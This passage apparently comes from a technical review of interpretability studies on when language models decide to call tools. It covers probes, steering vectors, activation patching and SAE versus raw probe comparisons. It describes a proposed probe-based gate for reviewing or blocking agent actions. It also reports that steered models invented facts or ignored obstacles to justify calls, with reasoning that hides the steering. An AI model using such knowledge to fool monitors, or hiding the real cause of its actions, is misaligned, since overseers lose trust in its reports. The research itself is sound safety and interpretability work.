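To locate the errors, Cheng and colleagues checked for each question whether the model needed a tool, whether the need probe at the last token and last layer detected that need, and whether the model called a tool. They counted an error of recognition when the probe was wrong and the model acted in line with it, and an error between recognition and action when the probe was right but the model did the opposite. Errors between recognition and action were by far the most common for both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on both tasks.

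This result depends on treating the probe's output as what the model recognizes. Replacing the probe with a constant answer of "not needed" shows how much it contributes. On Qwen3-8B's arithmetic problems, all 1,526 needless calls would then count as correct recognition followed by the wrong action, and the 140 missed calls would count as errors of recognition. The constant contains no information about the model, yet it would attribute 92% of the errors to the step from recognition to action. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same substitution gives only 22%, so the probe does make a difference there.

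Even there, any predictor much more accurate than the model's own behaviour would produce the same pattern. A classifier that counted the digits in each problem might do so, although its output would not be something the model knew. The tracing shows that the hidden state contains information that would have led to better decisions, but not that the model recognized the need and then ignored it.

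Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the errors occur mainly when the need signal is uncertain. They plotted the probe's probability against the model's probability of starting a call, and found many mismatches where the probe's output was close to 0 or 1. They conclude that uncertainty about the need isn't the cause. But the probe's confidence may not match the model's, because a probe with more weights than training examples can easily become overconfident.

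When Sun and colleagues instructed models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting, the two Llama models often wrote that they would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call. Llama-3.3-70B made no valid calls on the 2,250 single-step tasks, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. This failure is visible in the text, though it may have more to do with formatting a call than with judging whether one is needed.

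### Forcing the call to follow the probe

If a probe predicts when a tool is needed better than the model decides when to call one, it could be used to correct the model, whatever causes the mismatch. Cheng and colleagues tested this approach, which they call guided decoding, on the held-out 30% of questions. When their probe predicted a need, they forced the model to begin a tool call. Otherwise, they blocked the token that begins one.

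| Model and task | Mismatch before | Mismatch after | Never calling (all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

The seemingly large improvement is expected given the probe's accuracy. Guided decoding makes the model do whatever the probe predicts, so a mismatch remains exactly where the probe is wrong. The probe is right 90.6% of the time, which leaves a mismatch of 9.4%. This figure would be the same no matter how many questions the model had originally got right.

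The last column again comes from full-dataset counts, so it only approximates the baseline on the held-out questions. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, the mismatch fell by 32 points, but blocking every call would have cut it by about 27. On TruthfulQA, the probe beats that baseline by about six points, or about 16 of the roughly 245 test questions. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are much more convincing, because its probe beats the baseline by 26 points on arithmetic and 12 on TruthfulQA.

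These figures don't show whether the agent's answers improved. A forced search may return nothing useful, or the model may misread the results. To measure the benefit, researchers have to let the model finish the task and count both its correct answers and its tool calls.

### An opening sentence instead of a forced call

Sun and colleagues measured both with a gentler method called Probe&Prefill, which works as follows:

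1. The model processes the prompt as usual, and the system takes the hidden states at the last token from all layers.
2. The need probe turns them into a probability p, and the system compares p with a threshold τ.
3. If p is below τ, the system starts the model's response with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it starts it with "I need to use a tool for this question."
4. The model continues from that sentence and can still go against it.

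Raising τ makes the system suggest a direct answer more often, which reduces calls but risks more mistakes. (One passage in the paper has this reversed, but the paper's results match this description.) Suppose a search costs one cent and a wrong answer costs ten cents. If p were an accurate probability and a search always fixed the problem, searching would save money on average whenever p was above 0.1, so the best τ would be 0.1.

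In practice, p is not an exact probability, because Sun and colleagues halve the probe's total before applying σ, which pulls every p towards 0.5. For example, a total of 2.0 gives 0.73 instead of 0.88. An operator therefore has to choose τ by trial. On the 2,250 single-step tasks, Qwen3-4B answered 90.4% correctly with 1,707 calls at a τ of 0.3, compared with 89.2% and 2,118 calls by default. Raising τ to 0.9 cut the calls to 657 but lowered accuracy to 74.7%.

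The headline results are for a τ of 0.5:

| Model | Calls, default | Calls, Probe&Prefill | Accuracy, default | Accuracy, Probe&Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,709 | 2,128 | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,118 | 1,309 | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,211 | 1,227 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,404 | 1,155 | 94.1% | 90.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,708 | 2,381 | 79.5% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4,377 | 2,871 | 83.1% | 88.3% |

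On average, the method reduced tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. An earlier summary on Sun and colleagues' project page gave a 48% reduction for the same loss of accuracy. Telling the models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly reduced calls nearly as much but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. The probe adds less than 0.7 milliseconds per task, because the model has to process the prompt anyway.

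Across the six models, the number of calls fell by 0.66 per task on easy tasks, where calls are less often needed, and by 0.24 on hard ones. Training the model itself was less effective at reducing calls. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 900 examples of when to answer directly and when to use a tool. Its accuracy rose to 91.3%, but it made slightly more calls than before, and training on 6,000 examples didn't reduce them either.

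Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on average, but it fell by 9.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and rose by 5.2 for Llama-3.3-70B. The probe probably contributed little to that gain. Raising τ from 0.1 to 0.9 switches many of the opening sentences from recommending a tool to recommending a direct answer, yet Llama-3.3-70B's calls fell only from 2,976 to 2,804, and its accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 89.2%. It seems to have benefited from having an opening sentence, whichever one it got. The four Qwen models respond more to the choice of sentence, and their averages are similar to the overall ones, with about 39% fewer calls and a loss of 1.5 points.

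Sun and colleagues also tried forcing the output format by starting the response with the first characters of either a final answer or a tool call. This made the Llama models follow the probe but lowered their accuracy. For Llama-3.3-70B, calls now ranged from 3,609 down to 366, but accuracy fell from 79.0% to 33.9%, probably because a model forced to begin with its final answer can't work through the problem first. Forcing worked better for Llama-3.1-8B, where a τ of 0.3 reduced calls by 20% and accuracy by 1.6 points.

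On the 450 chained tasks, simple instructions did better against Probe&Prefill. Probe&Prefill cut Qwen3-4B's calls from 1,719 to 437 and raised its accuracy from 82.1% to 85.3%, but the instruction to use tools sparingly cut calls to 83, with an accuracy of 83.6%. Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, called too few tools by default. Probe&Prefill raised its calls by 82% and its accuracy from 62.4% to 80.3%, while an instruction that made tool use mandatory raised accuracy to 77.8%.

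### A warning for missed calls

Both of these methods change what the model does, whereas Tatsat and Shater propose using the need probe to warn an operator. They replayed 760 held-out Nemotron episodes with GPT-OSS 20B and compared its decisions with the recorded ones. The model missed 34.2% of the recorded calls and made a needless call at 7.7% of the other steps. When it called a tool, it named the right one 90.8% of the time, so its main weakness was failing to make a call.

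The probe flagged about 258 of the 343 missed calls, or 75%, almost the same as its ordinary recall of 74%. If it had mainly been detecting whether GPT-OSS was about to call a tool, it should have done much worse on the steps where the model didn't. So the probe picks up something beyond the model's own tendency to call a tool. But some of the recorded calls may not have been necessary.

The probe's false-alarm rate of 23% makes it a poor candidate for guided decoding. If GPT-OSS always followed the probe, it would match the record at about 75.3% of the steps, which is the probe's accuracy in the held-out test. Without the probe, it matched the record at 78.6% of the steps. Following the probe would therefore make the model slightly less accurate, even though the probe detects three-quarters of the calls the model misses.

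Tatsat and Shater instead suggest a rule that combines the need probe with a risk probe and decides whether to allow, review or block the next action:

| Reading and planned action | Response |
|---|---|
| Need is high, but no call is planned | Pause the agent or send the step for review |
| Need is low, but a call is planned | Flag the call as possibly unnecessary |
| Risk is high | Run the call in a sandbox, block it or ask for approval |
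| None of these | Allow the step |

For example, if an agent is about to recite last year's balance sheet from memory and the need score is high, the rule would hold the answer back until someone had checked it. But the rule depends on what the agent plans to do, and the model hasn't written anything when the reading is taken. One solution would be to let the model write its answer or call, then hold that back until the check is complete. Another would be to use a call probe, which would add its own errors.

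Tatsat and Shater propose the rule but did not test it as a working gate. In the replay, they counted how many missed calls the probe flagged, but no warning changed what the agent did next. The replay does allow a rough estimate of reviewers' workload. GPT-OSS was right to answer without a tool at about 865 steps, so a false-alarm rate of 23% would produce about 200 false warnings. With the 258 correct ones, reviewers would get about 460 warnings of missed calls in 760 episodes, a little over half of them correct.

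## Where in the model does the decision to call a tool form?

Monitoring or changing a model's decision to call a tool requires choosing which layer to read or modify. Probes seem to offer some guidance. Tatsat and Shater read six layers of GPT-OSS 20B, and 13 of their 20 highest-ranked SAE features came from layer 23, the last of the six, where an even spread would have put three or four. They conclude that the signal about tool decisions is concentrated in late layers.

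### What a reading at one layer can show

The count is weak evidence of where the decision forms. What an early layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. If layer 10 wrote the signal, a probe could still read it at layer 23. So a good reading at a late layer shows only that the signal formed at or before that layer.

The count also depends on the SAEs. Each layer has its own SAE, and one may use a single feature for what another splits among several. Suppose the SAE for layer 15 has one feature for requests about current figures, while the SAE for layer 23 has separate features for prices, dates and company accounts. Layer 23 could then take three places in the ranking with the same information. And if features in two layers are nearly identical, the lasso that trains the GPT-OSS probe may arbitrarily keep one and drop the other.

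Tatsat and Shater also set highly ranked features to zero and reran the probe. This shows which features the probe relies on, but the zeroing did not change the model's own computation. They leave for future work whether the features affect the model's tool calls.

The need probes of Sun and colleagues don't point to late layers either. Besides the probes on all layers together, they trained one on each model's middle layer and one on its last. These are the AUROCs on the single-step test tasks:

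| Model | Middle layer | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.835 | 0.863 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.916 | 0.893 | 0.948 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.894 | 0.880 | 0.927 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.920 | 0.929 | 0.957 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.952 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.936 |

Probes on the middle and last layers average 0.900 and 0.898, so the layers between them add almost nothing to what a probe can read. A probe that combines all layers scores 0.02 to 0.03 higher than the better of the two. Sun and colleagues infer that the information is distributed across the network. That may be right, but the combined probe could also score higher if every layer held the same signal with different noise, because a weighted sum would average out some of the noise. They tested only two single layers per model, and another layer may score higher than either.

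Cheng and colleagues probed much more widely, at every layer and many token positions. The patterns look similar for the two models in each family, Qwen and Llama. The call is easiest to read near the end of the question and in late layers, but early layers often work too. At the last token, the call probe for Llama-3.1-70B reached an MCC of 0.4 on arithmetic in at least 75 of the 80 layers.

If a probe can predict a tool call from the first few layers, it is probably detecting features of the question that predict the call, not a decision the model has already made. For example, if a model tends to use the calculator for long multiplications, a probe only has to recognise a long multiplication. Knowing which layers a probe works on is therefore not enough to tell whether it is detecting the decision or this sort of clue.

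### Changing one verb

To find where the signal acts, researchers have to change a hidden state and see whether the output changes. Gong and colleagues did this with pairs of prompts that differ in one word. In their main experiment, on Qwen3-8B, the prompt offers one tool, which writes a file. The user's request starts with "Save the function body in solve.py" or "Explore the function body in solve.py", followed by the same code. The model calls the tool for "save" and replies in text for "explore".

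The 500 pairs used five execution verbs (add, build, complete, save and write) and five analysis verbs (discuss, explore, inspect, review and study). The coding tasks came from four public benchmarks. Of the pairs, 300 were used for analysis and 200 for testing.

The effect of a verb depends on the tool. With the file-writing tool, the model made a call on 4% of prompts using "review" and 100% of prompts using "write". With a tool for submitting reviews, those rates were 100% and 34%. The model evidently responds to whether the tool can do what the user asks, not to a fixed list of words.

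Activation patching then shows where the verb's influence sits at each layer:

1. Run the model on the "save" prompt and store its hidden states.
2. Run it on the "explore" prompt, but at one layer and one token, replace the hidden state with the stored one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the most likely first token is now the marker that opens a tool call.

The patch takes effect at the verb in early layers and at the last token of the prompt in later layers, so the verb's influence moves to the last token in between. At layer 24 of 36, replacing the last token's state restored the call on all the held-out analysis prompts.

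Some of this success is automatic, since a patch at the last token after the final layer would always reproduce the other prompt's first output token. The result is informative because the patch already works every time with a third of the layers still to run.

Gong and colleagues also trained linear probes on the last token's state to distinguish the two kinds of request, and the AUROC passed 0.9 at layer 1. In these pairs, the verb determines whether the model calls a tool, so a probe that detects the verb predicts the call more than 20 layers before the last token's state controls it.

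### The tool-call vector

Patching copies a whole hidden state, including everything it holds about the particular coding task. To isolate what the pairs have in common, Gong and colleagues took the difference between the two states in each pair, at layer 24 and the last token, and averaged it over the 300 training pairs:

μ = (1/300) Σ [h(execution promptᵢ) − h(analysis promptᵢ)]

The average difference, μ, is called the tool-call vector. If hidden states had two entries and the differences for two pairs were (4, 1) and (4, −1), their average would be (4, 0). Averaging keeps the first entry, which changes in the same way whenever the verb changes, and cancels the second, which depends on the task.

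Adding μ to the hidden state of each held-out analysis prompt raised the call rate from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it on execution prompts lowered the rate from 100% to 0%. The model's score for the call marker, before conversion to a probability, originally averaged 25.11 on analysis prompts and 32.28 on execution prompts. Adding μ raised the analysis average to 32.50, an increase of 1.03 times the original gap between the two. Subtracting μ lowered the execution average to 24.80, a decrease of 1.04 times that gap.

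Given the patching result, a vector that works on average is no great surprise. What is new is that one vector works for every prompt, whatever the coding task. In a separate test, Gong and colleagues fitted a new vector at each of four neighbouring layers:

| Layer | Calls on analysis prompts after adding | Calls on execution prompts after subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 82.0% | 45.7% |
| 23 | 100% | 12.0% |
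| 24 | 100% | 0% |
| 25 | 100% | 0% |

Random vectors of the same length had little effect except at layer 24, where adding one produced calls on 18.7% of the analysis prompts. The decision at that layer is therefore sensitive to some disturbances unrelated to the verb.

The clean switch between 0% and 100% is also partly due to how they chose the pairs. They kept a pair only if the model called the tool for one verb and replied in text for the other, so the results don't cover prompts where the verb made no difference. Even with this screening, μ might represent the kind of request rather than the decision to call the tool, because every execution prompt asks for something to be done and every analysis prompt asks for a discussion.

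### Requests of other kinds

Gong and colleagues tried the vector from the coding prompts on web searches, database queries and emails, with 100 held-out pairs for each. They adjusted its length to each domain but kept its direction. The vector switched every decision, both from calling a tool to answering in text and the reverse, while a random vector of equal length switched none. With an email tool in the prompt, adding the vector made the model start a call on all 100 prompts that it would otherwise have answered in text. They checked only the marker that opens the call, so it's unclear whether usable emails would have followed. They warn that the same intervention could trigger calls that the user doesn't want.

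These prompts still follow the coding prompts' layout and depend on a single verb. A harder test used 600 requests that contain no instruction, such as questions starting with "Is it true that" and remarks that the user hasn't done something yet. Qwen3-8B responded to many of them with a call, and on 160 of those, subtracting the vector suppressed 93.1% of the calls. At 1.5 times the strength, it suppressed all of them, compared with 16.2% for a random vector. This suggests that the vector does more than distinguish one set of verbs from another.

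The most realistic test used the long telecom-support conversations from τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer support. Subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of the calls (73 of 199), and adding it turned 70.0% of the text replies (140 of 200) into calls. A random vector suppressed 1.5% of the calls and turned 0% of the text replies into calls.

So the vector matters outside the coding prompts too. But almost two-thirds of the calls still happened without it, although the paper describes it as causally necessary. In a long support conversation, other parts of the hidden state may be enough to start a call, or the vector may need to be stronger than it was on coding prompts. Gong and colleagues report only one strength for this test.

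### A readiness to call, and what suppresses it

Gong and colleagues argue that the prompt makes the model ready to call the tool before it processes the verb, and that "explore" suppresses this readiness rather than "save" creating it.

To test the first half of this account, they removed parts of the prompt and measured the probability that Qwen3-8B starts a tool call. They used neutral verbs such as "consider" and "handle" as well as the analysis verbs.

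| Parts of the prompt besides the request | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool description and format template | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| The same without the tool description | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| The same without the format template | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The format template, which specifies how to write a call, has by far the largest effect. With the template and no tool description, the model was almost certain to open a call. The tool description makes the model respond to the verb, and neutral text of the same length was a poor substitute for the description.

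The near-zero row is only weak evidence that the model didn't try to use the tool without the template. The measurement counts only calls that begin with the marker, and the template is the only part of the prompt that mentions the marker, so the model might have tried to use the tool in some other format.

The prompt alone also doesn't trigger calls, since the model made none in response to a greeting, an empty message or an unrelated question. The model called a tool 32.3% of the time when the coding task had no verb, 86.7% with a neutral verb, 100% with an execution verb and 0% with an analysis verb. Whether the verbs mainly promote or suppress calls therefore depends on the baseline. An analysis verb lowers the call rate by 87 percentage points compared with a neutral verb, but by only 32 compared with no verb. An execution verb raises it by 13 and 68 points, respectively. The neutral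 verbs included "use" and "process", which may already suggest that the user wants something done.

The evidence for suppression from inside the model is more direct. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that then transforms each token's vector separately. Gong and colleagues measured how far apart the two prompts of a pair lie along the tool-call vector at each layer. The gap is close to zero for the first fifteen layers and grows sharply from layer 20 to layer 23, where the MLPs contribute 77.7% of the growth. (The early layers do distinguish the verbs, as the probe at layer 1 shows, but not yet in the direction of the vector.)

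To see which parts of the MLPs are responsible, they used transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding its own input it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input:

MLP(x) ≈ b + Σ a_f(x) w_f

Here a_f(x) is the activation of feature f, which is never negative, and w_f is the direction that the feature adds to the residual stream. With μ̂ for the tool-call vector scaled to length 1, each feature contributes to the gap between the two prompts as follows:

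κ_f = (mean a_f on execution prompts − mean a_f on analysis prompts) × (w_f · μ̂)

A feature might be inactive on execution prompts, have an activation of 10 on analysis prompts and point against the vector, with w_f · μ̂ = −0.5. Its contribution is then (0 − 10) × (−0.5) = 5. Another might be active only on execution prompts, at 6, and point towards a call, with w_f · μ̂ = +0.5. Its contribution is (6 − 0) × 0.5 = 3. Both widen the gap, the first by reducing the push towards a call on "explore" and the second by increasing it on "save".

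In layer 20, the features that are more active on execution prompts contribute more than those that are more active on analysis prompts. In layers 21 to 23, the analysis features contribute more, and in layer 23 their total is 5.98, compared with 1.43 for the execution features. Over all four layers, the analysis features contribute about twice as much. Most of the strongest analysis features oppose the vector. One of them, in layer 23, points towards words such as "none" and "nothing" and is most active on "discuss" and "explore".

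Gong and colleagues then switched off the five strongest suppressing features, out of 655,360 features in the four layers. The share of analysis prompts that led to a call rose from 3.0% to 25.5%, while switching off random features from the same layers gave 2.5%. So the five features do suppress calls, but about three-quarters of the prompts still got a text reply.

A further experiment swapped the MLP outputs of layers 20 to 23 between the two prompts of each pair. On a scale along the vector where the average analysis state is 0 and the average execution state is 60, removing the five features moved analysis prompts to about 5, and the model called a tool on 25.5% of them. The swap moved execution prompts down to about 16, where the model still called on 93%, and analysis prompts up to about 45, where it called on 95%. The model seems to call over most of the range and refrain only near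 the analysis end, much as the suppression account would predict. Position along the vector doesn't fully explain the behavior, though. When the researchers left execution prompts at 16 but restored the rest of their hidden state, the share of calls fell to 58%.

After layer 24, the model turns this state into an actual call. Three attention heads in layers 29 and 33 attend more to the format template on execution prompts, and they add to the score of the call marker. A feature in layer 34 that responds to the boundaries of tool descriptions does the same. Giving that one feature its execution-side value raised calls on analysis prompts to 37.0%, compared with 6.5% for a control feature. The sequence in Qwen3-8B is roughly this:

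| Layer | What the measurements show at the last token |
|---|---|
| 1 | A probe can tell the two kinds of request apart |
| 20–23 | The gap along the tool-call vector grows sharply |
| 24 | Adding or subtracting the vector switches the decision |
| 27 | The model's output step, applied early, gives the call marker a clearly higher score on execution prompts |
| 33–35 | The MLPs make their largest direct contributions to the marker's score |

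This depends on many components rather than a small group. An automated search found 18 components that could restore the full difference in scores, but random sets of the same size restored 98% of it. A different search ranked the connections between components, and keeping the top 100,000 recovered only 81%. The vector is a convenient place to intervene because it combines the outputs of many components.

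### Six more models

Gong and colleagues repeated the main tests on six other models, using separate pairs and a separate vector for each. In the table, the suppression ratio is the total contribution of features more active on analysis prompts divided by the total contribution of features more active on execution prompts. The last two columns are for τ²-Bench conversations.

| Model | Layer | Calls restored by patching | Suppression ratio | Calls suppressed | Text replies turned into calls |
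|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26 of 36 | 100% | 3.26 | 61.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 of 36 | 100% | 1.99 | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 of 40 | 100% | 2.41 | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31 of 32 | 99.0% | 1.58 | 88.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31 of 32 | 100% | 1.30 | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 25 of 40 | 100% | 1.61 | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 35 of 40 | 93.5% | 2.11 | 95.5% | 45.0% |

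The suppression ratio is above one in every model, so the asymmetry isn't peculiar to Qwen3-8B. But the ratio is modest in Qwen3.5-9B, and Gong and colleagues report the prompt-removal and five-feature tests only for Qwen3-8B. This ratio is therefore the main evidence for the suppression account in the other models.

Patching is also less informative in the two Qwen3.5 models than in Mistral. Layers are numbered from zero and the patch is applied to the state entering a layer, so in the Qwen3.5 models only the final layer runs after the patch. A patch that late is almost bound to restore the call, so its success reveals little about where the decision formed. In Mistral, the patch worked on every prompt with 15 layers still to run.

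The results on τ²-Bench vary widely. Adding the vector to Qwen3.5-4B turned only 7.5% of text replies into calls, even though its training pairs came from the benchmark's telecom part and should have been the best match. Mistral's pairs also came from telecom, but it was tested on retail conversations. For Qwen3.5-9B, a random vector suppressed 17.3% of calls, so part of the 91.3% suppression with the actual vector may come from general disruption.

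### Before the written reasoning

In these experiments, the first output token determines whether the model calls a tool. If a model writes out its reasoning first, hundreds of tokens can come between the prompt and the call. Esakkiraja and colleagues studied this case with Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Their probes for predicting tool calls performed well even before the first reasoning token, and the best ones used activations from the middle to late layers. The prediction made before the reasoning matched the one made at its end more than 80% of the time.

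The experiments used two benchmarks. When2Call, from NVIDIA, includes requests that the model should answer directly, decline or clarify by asking a question. The other combines two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one where the tools fit the request and one where they don't. A call is the right response to about 57% of the requests in When2Call, so always guessing "call" would also match the final prediction fairly often. In both benchmarks, the outcome is easy to predict when the prompt offers no suitable tool. The early readings therefore show that the outcome is predictable from the prompt, but not that the model has already decided.

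Steering is a better test. Esakkiraja and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of the examples without a call from the average of those with one, using the states just before the reasoning. They added a multiple of this vector to push the model towards a call, or subtracted it to push the other way. At the strongest setting, on 100 held-out examples for each direction, the model changed its decision this often:

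| Model and benchmark | Call to no call | No call to call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, reasoning off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, reasoning off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the direction matters. But the effect is much less reliable here than on the verb pairs of Gong and colleagues, where adding the vector at its original length switched every decision. The strongest setting here was 12 times the original length, and 30 times for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. Cheng and colleagues had more success using the direction of their call probe, but only after choosing among several strengths.

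The experiment also doesn't isolate a decision made before the reasoning. The researchers took the vector from that point but kept adding it while the model wrote its response, so it could influence every step of the reasoning. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with its reasoning switched on, with more than twice as many changes on When2Call, which suggests that much of the effect goes through the reasoning text. This difference would be hard to explain if the reasoning only justified a decision the model had already made.

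Steering often made the reasoning longer. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B away from tool calls on When2Call, the average reasoning length grew from 537 to 741 tokens where the decision changed, and from 208 to 477 where it didn't. In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and steering direction, the cases where the decision changed had longer reasoning even before steering. These were probably closer decisions, which a push in either direction could change.

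They also asked two other language models to compare the reasoning with and without steering. The two judges agreed on a description for 161 of the cases in which steering had produced a new call. In 108 of them, the steered model had justified the call by inventing a fact, a value or something the user wanted. In another 48, it had recognized an obstacle but disregarded it. For example, one user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning ended in a call to set the volume to 100.

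These excuses are partly a product of the test. The model had originally declined to call a tool, often because a detail or a suitable tool was missing, so it could hardly justify a call without inventing something or ignoring the gap. When steering suppressed a call, the reasoning was more likely to become hesitant. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model searched immediately. The steered model raised doubts about the format of the city name, wrote almost three times as much, and ended by asking for the state. Its transcript reads like a cautious request for more detail and shows no sign that a steering vector caused it.

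## What do sparse autoencoder features add to a plain probe?

Tatsat and Shater built their need probes on SAE features, but they also trained probes on the same averaged hidden states without an SAE. These raw probes were more accurate on held-out Nemotron steps with both models:

| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probe | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| SAE probe | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Always answering "needed" (approximate) | 51.5% | 50.9% |

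The raw probes beat the constant baseline by about 30 points. The SAE probes lost about a fifth of that advantage with GPT-OSS and a third with Gemma. With GPT-OSS, the raw probe missed 18% of the needed calls and gave false alarms on 18% of the other steps, compared with 26% and 23% for the SAE probe.

The two GPT-OSS probes were tested on slightly different sets of steps (1,935 for the raw probe and 1,993 for the SAE probe), but this can hardly explain the gap. Even if the SAE probe got all 58 extra steps wrong, excluding them would raise its accuracy to only 77.6%.

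Tatsat and Shater call the comparison preliminary and don't claim that SAEs make a monitor more accurate. They prefer the SAE probe because an operator can trace an alert to named features, which they consider important for audits in fields such as finance.

### Where the accuracy goes

An SAE learns to keep its reconstruction error small, regardless of what information the error contains, so it can lose a small signal that would help predict tool calls.

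Feature selection then discards most of what remains. The SAE for layer 23 of GPT-OSS alone has more than 106,000 features, and the need probe keeps 200 in total from all six layers. The selection ranks each feature separately, so it can drop one that is useful only in combination with others. Suppose feature A responds both to a need for fresh data and to formal wording, and feature B responds only to formal wording. B alone doesn't help predict whether a tool is needed, so the selection drops it, although A minus B would isolate the need for data. But the number of features kept can't be the whole explanation, because the Gemma probe kept 2,000 and lost more accuracy.

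Encoding the average of 32 hidden states, as Tatsat and Shater do, may also do harm:

z = φ(W_enc · (1/32) Σ h_t + b_enc)

The more natural procedure for an SAE trained on single tokens would be to encode each token and then average the features:

z = (1/32) Σ φ(W_enc h_t + b_enc)

Encoding each token and then averaging would give the same result as averaging first and then encoding, were it not for φ, the function that sets most features to zero. Suppose a feature's value before φ is 3 at one of 32 tokens and −1 at the other 31. With ReLU as φ, encoding each token first gives 3 at one token and 0 at the rest, an average of about 0.09. Averaging first gives (3 − 31)/32, or about −0.88, which ReLU sets to zero, so the feature's strong activation at one token is lost.

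Applying TopK to an average over tokens can also activate a feature that was active at none of them. Suppose an SAE keeps only its largest feature, and three features have the values (5, 3, 0) at one token and (0, 3, 5) at the next. The SAE keeps the first feature at the first token and the third feature at the second. The average is (2.5, 3, 2.5), from which the SAE keeps the second feature.

A raw probe doesn't have this problem. It applies no φ before summing, so its total for the average state is exactly the average of its totals for the 32 tokens. Tatsat and Shater don't test how much each of these steps contributes to the loss. They could measure this by encoding the tokens separately, or by training a raw probe on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ.

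### Raw and SAE probes on other tasks

Raw probes usually outperform probes on sparse autoencoder features, even without the averaging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. None of the tasks involved tools. The probes read only the last token, mainly in Google's Gemma-2-9B.

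Their main test measures whether a practitioner gains from having SAE probes available. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from five methods that use raw hidden states and then from a pool that also included SAE probes. They compared the two choices on fresh test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an SAE probe from the larger pool on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the original five methods.

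They had expected SAEs to be more useful under harder conditions, because a probe with a few meaningful inputs should overfit less. They tried small training sets, rare classes and randomly flipped labels, but SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of these conditions.

SAE probes also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A feature with a clear meaning in the training data may therefore be narrower than it appears.

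In a follow-up experiment relevant to the averaging problem, Kantamneni and colleagues encoded every token of the prompts in 60 of the tasks and took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. SAE probes using these values beat the raw last-token probes on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2% when the SAE probes also used only the last token. But the raw probes were still limited to a single token. When the researchers added a raw probe that learns how to weight the tokens across the whole prompt, the SAE probes won on only 8.7% of tasks.

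*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports the opposite result. Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the Japanese online retailer Rakuten wanted to detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's agents. They trained their probes on synthetic messages to avoid using customers' private data, then tested them on real messages in English and Japanese. SAE probes found more of the private data than raw probes, and their performance dropped less from synthetic to real messages.

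However, the best SAE probe used a random forest and the best raw probe used XGBoost, both nonlinear classifiers that combine many decision trees. A tree usually splits on one input at a time, which suits SAE features better than the entries of a hidden state, because each entry mixes many meanings. The advantage might therefore be smaller with linear probes.

Goodfire suggests other reasons its results differ from those of Kantamneni and colleagues, including a larger shift between training and test data, a smaller SAE and the use of Japanese. The raw probes did better than the SAE probes in a test on English-only synthetic data. A small language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes on one measure of recall and beat them on another.

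An agent's need for a tool is a different kind of target from a phone number, which appears in the text. Still, the Rakuten result is a good reason to test both kinds of probe on data from the real system. Tatsat and Shater's test on a second benchmark, BFCL, had no consistent winner.

### What an auditor learns from the labels

An SAE probe's score is easy to break down, because each feature adds its weight times its activation to the total. Suppose three features are active at the balance-sheet step, and their contributions are as follows:

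| Part of the total | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "numbers and numerical data" | +1.1 |
| "legal and formal language" | +0.5 |
| "coordinates, measurements" | −0.2 |
| Constant b | −0.4 |
| Total | 1.0 |

The probe gives a 73% chance that the step needs a tool, and the auditor can see that the feature for numbers contributed most. The contributions are invented, but the three labels come from Tatsat and Shater's list for the five top-ranked need features in GPT-OSS. The other two labels on that list are "mathematical expressions, numbers" and "numerical values, sequences".

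The labels for Gemma are even less specific. They include "punctuation, numbers, list sequences", "high-freq common words, punctuation" and "nouns: projects, systems, structures". None of the ten labels refers to missing information, outdated facts or a request to look something up.

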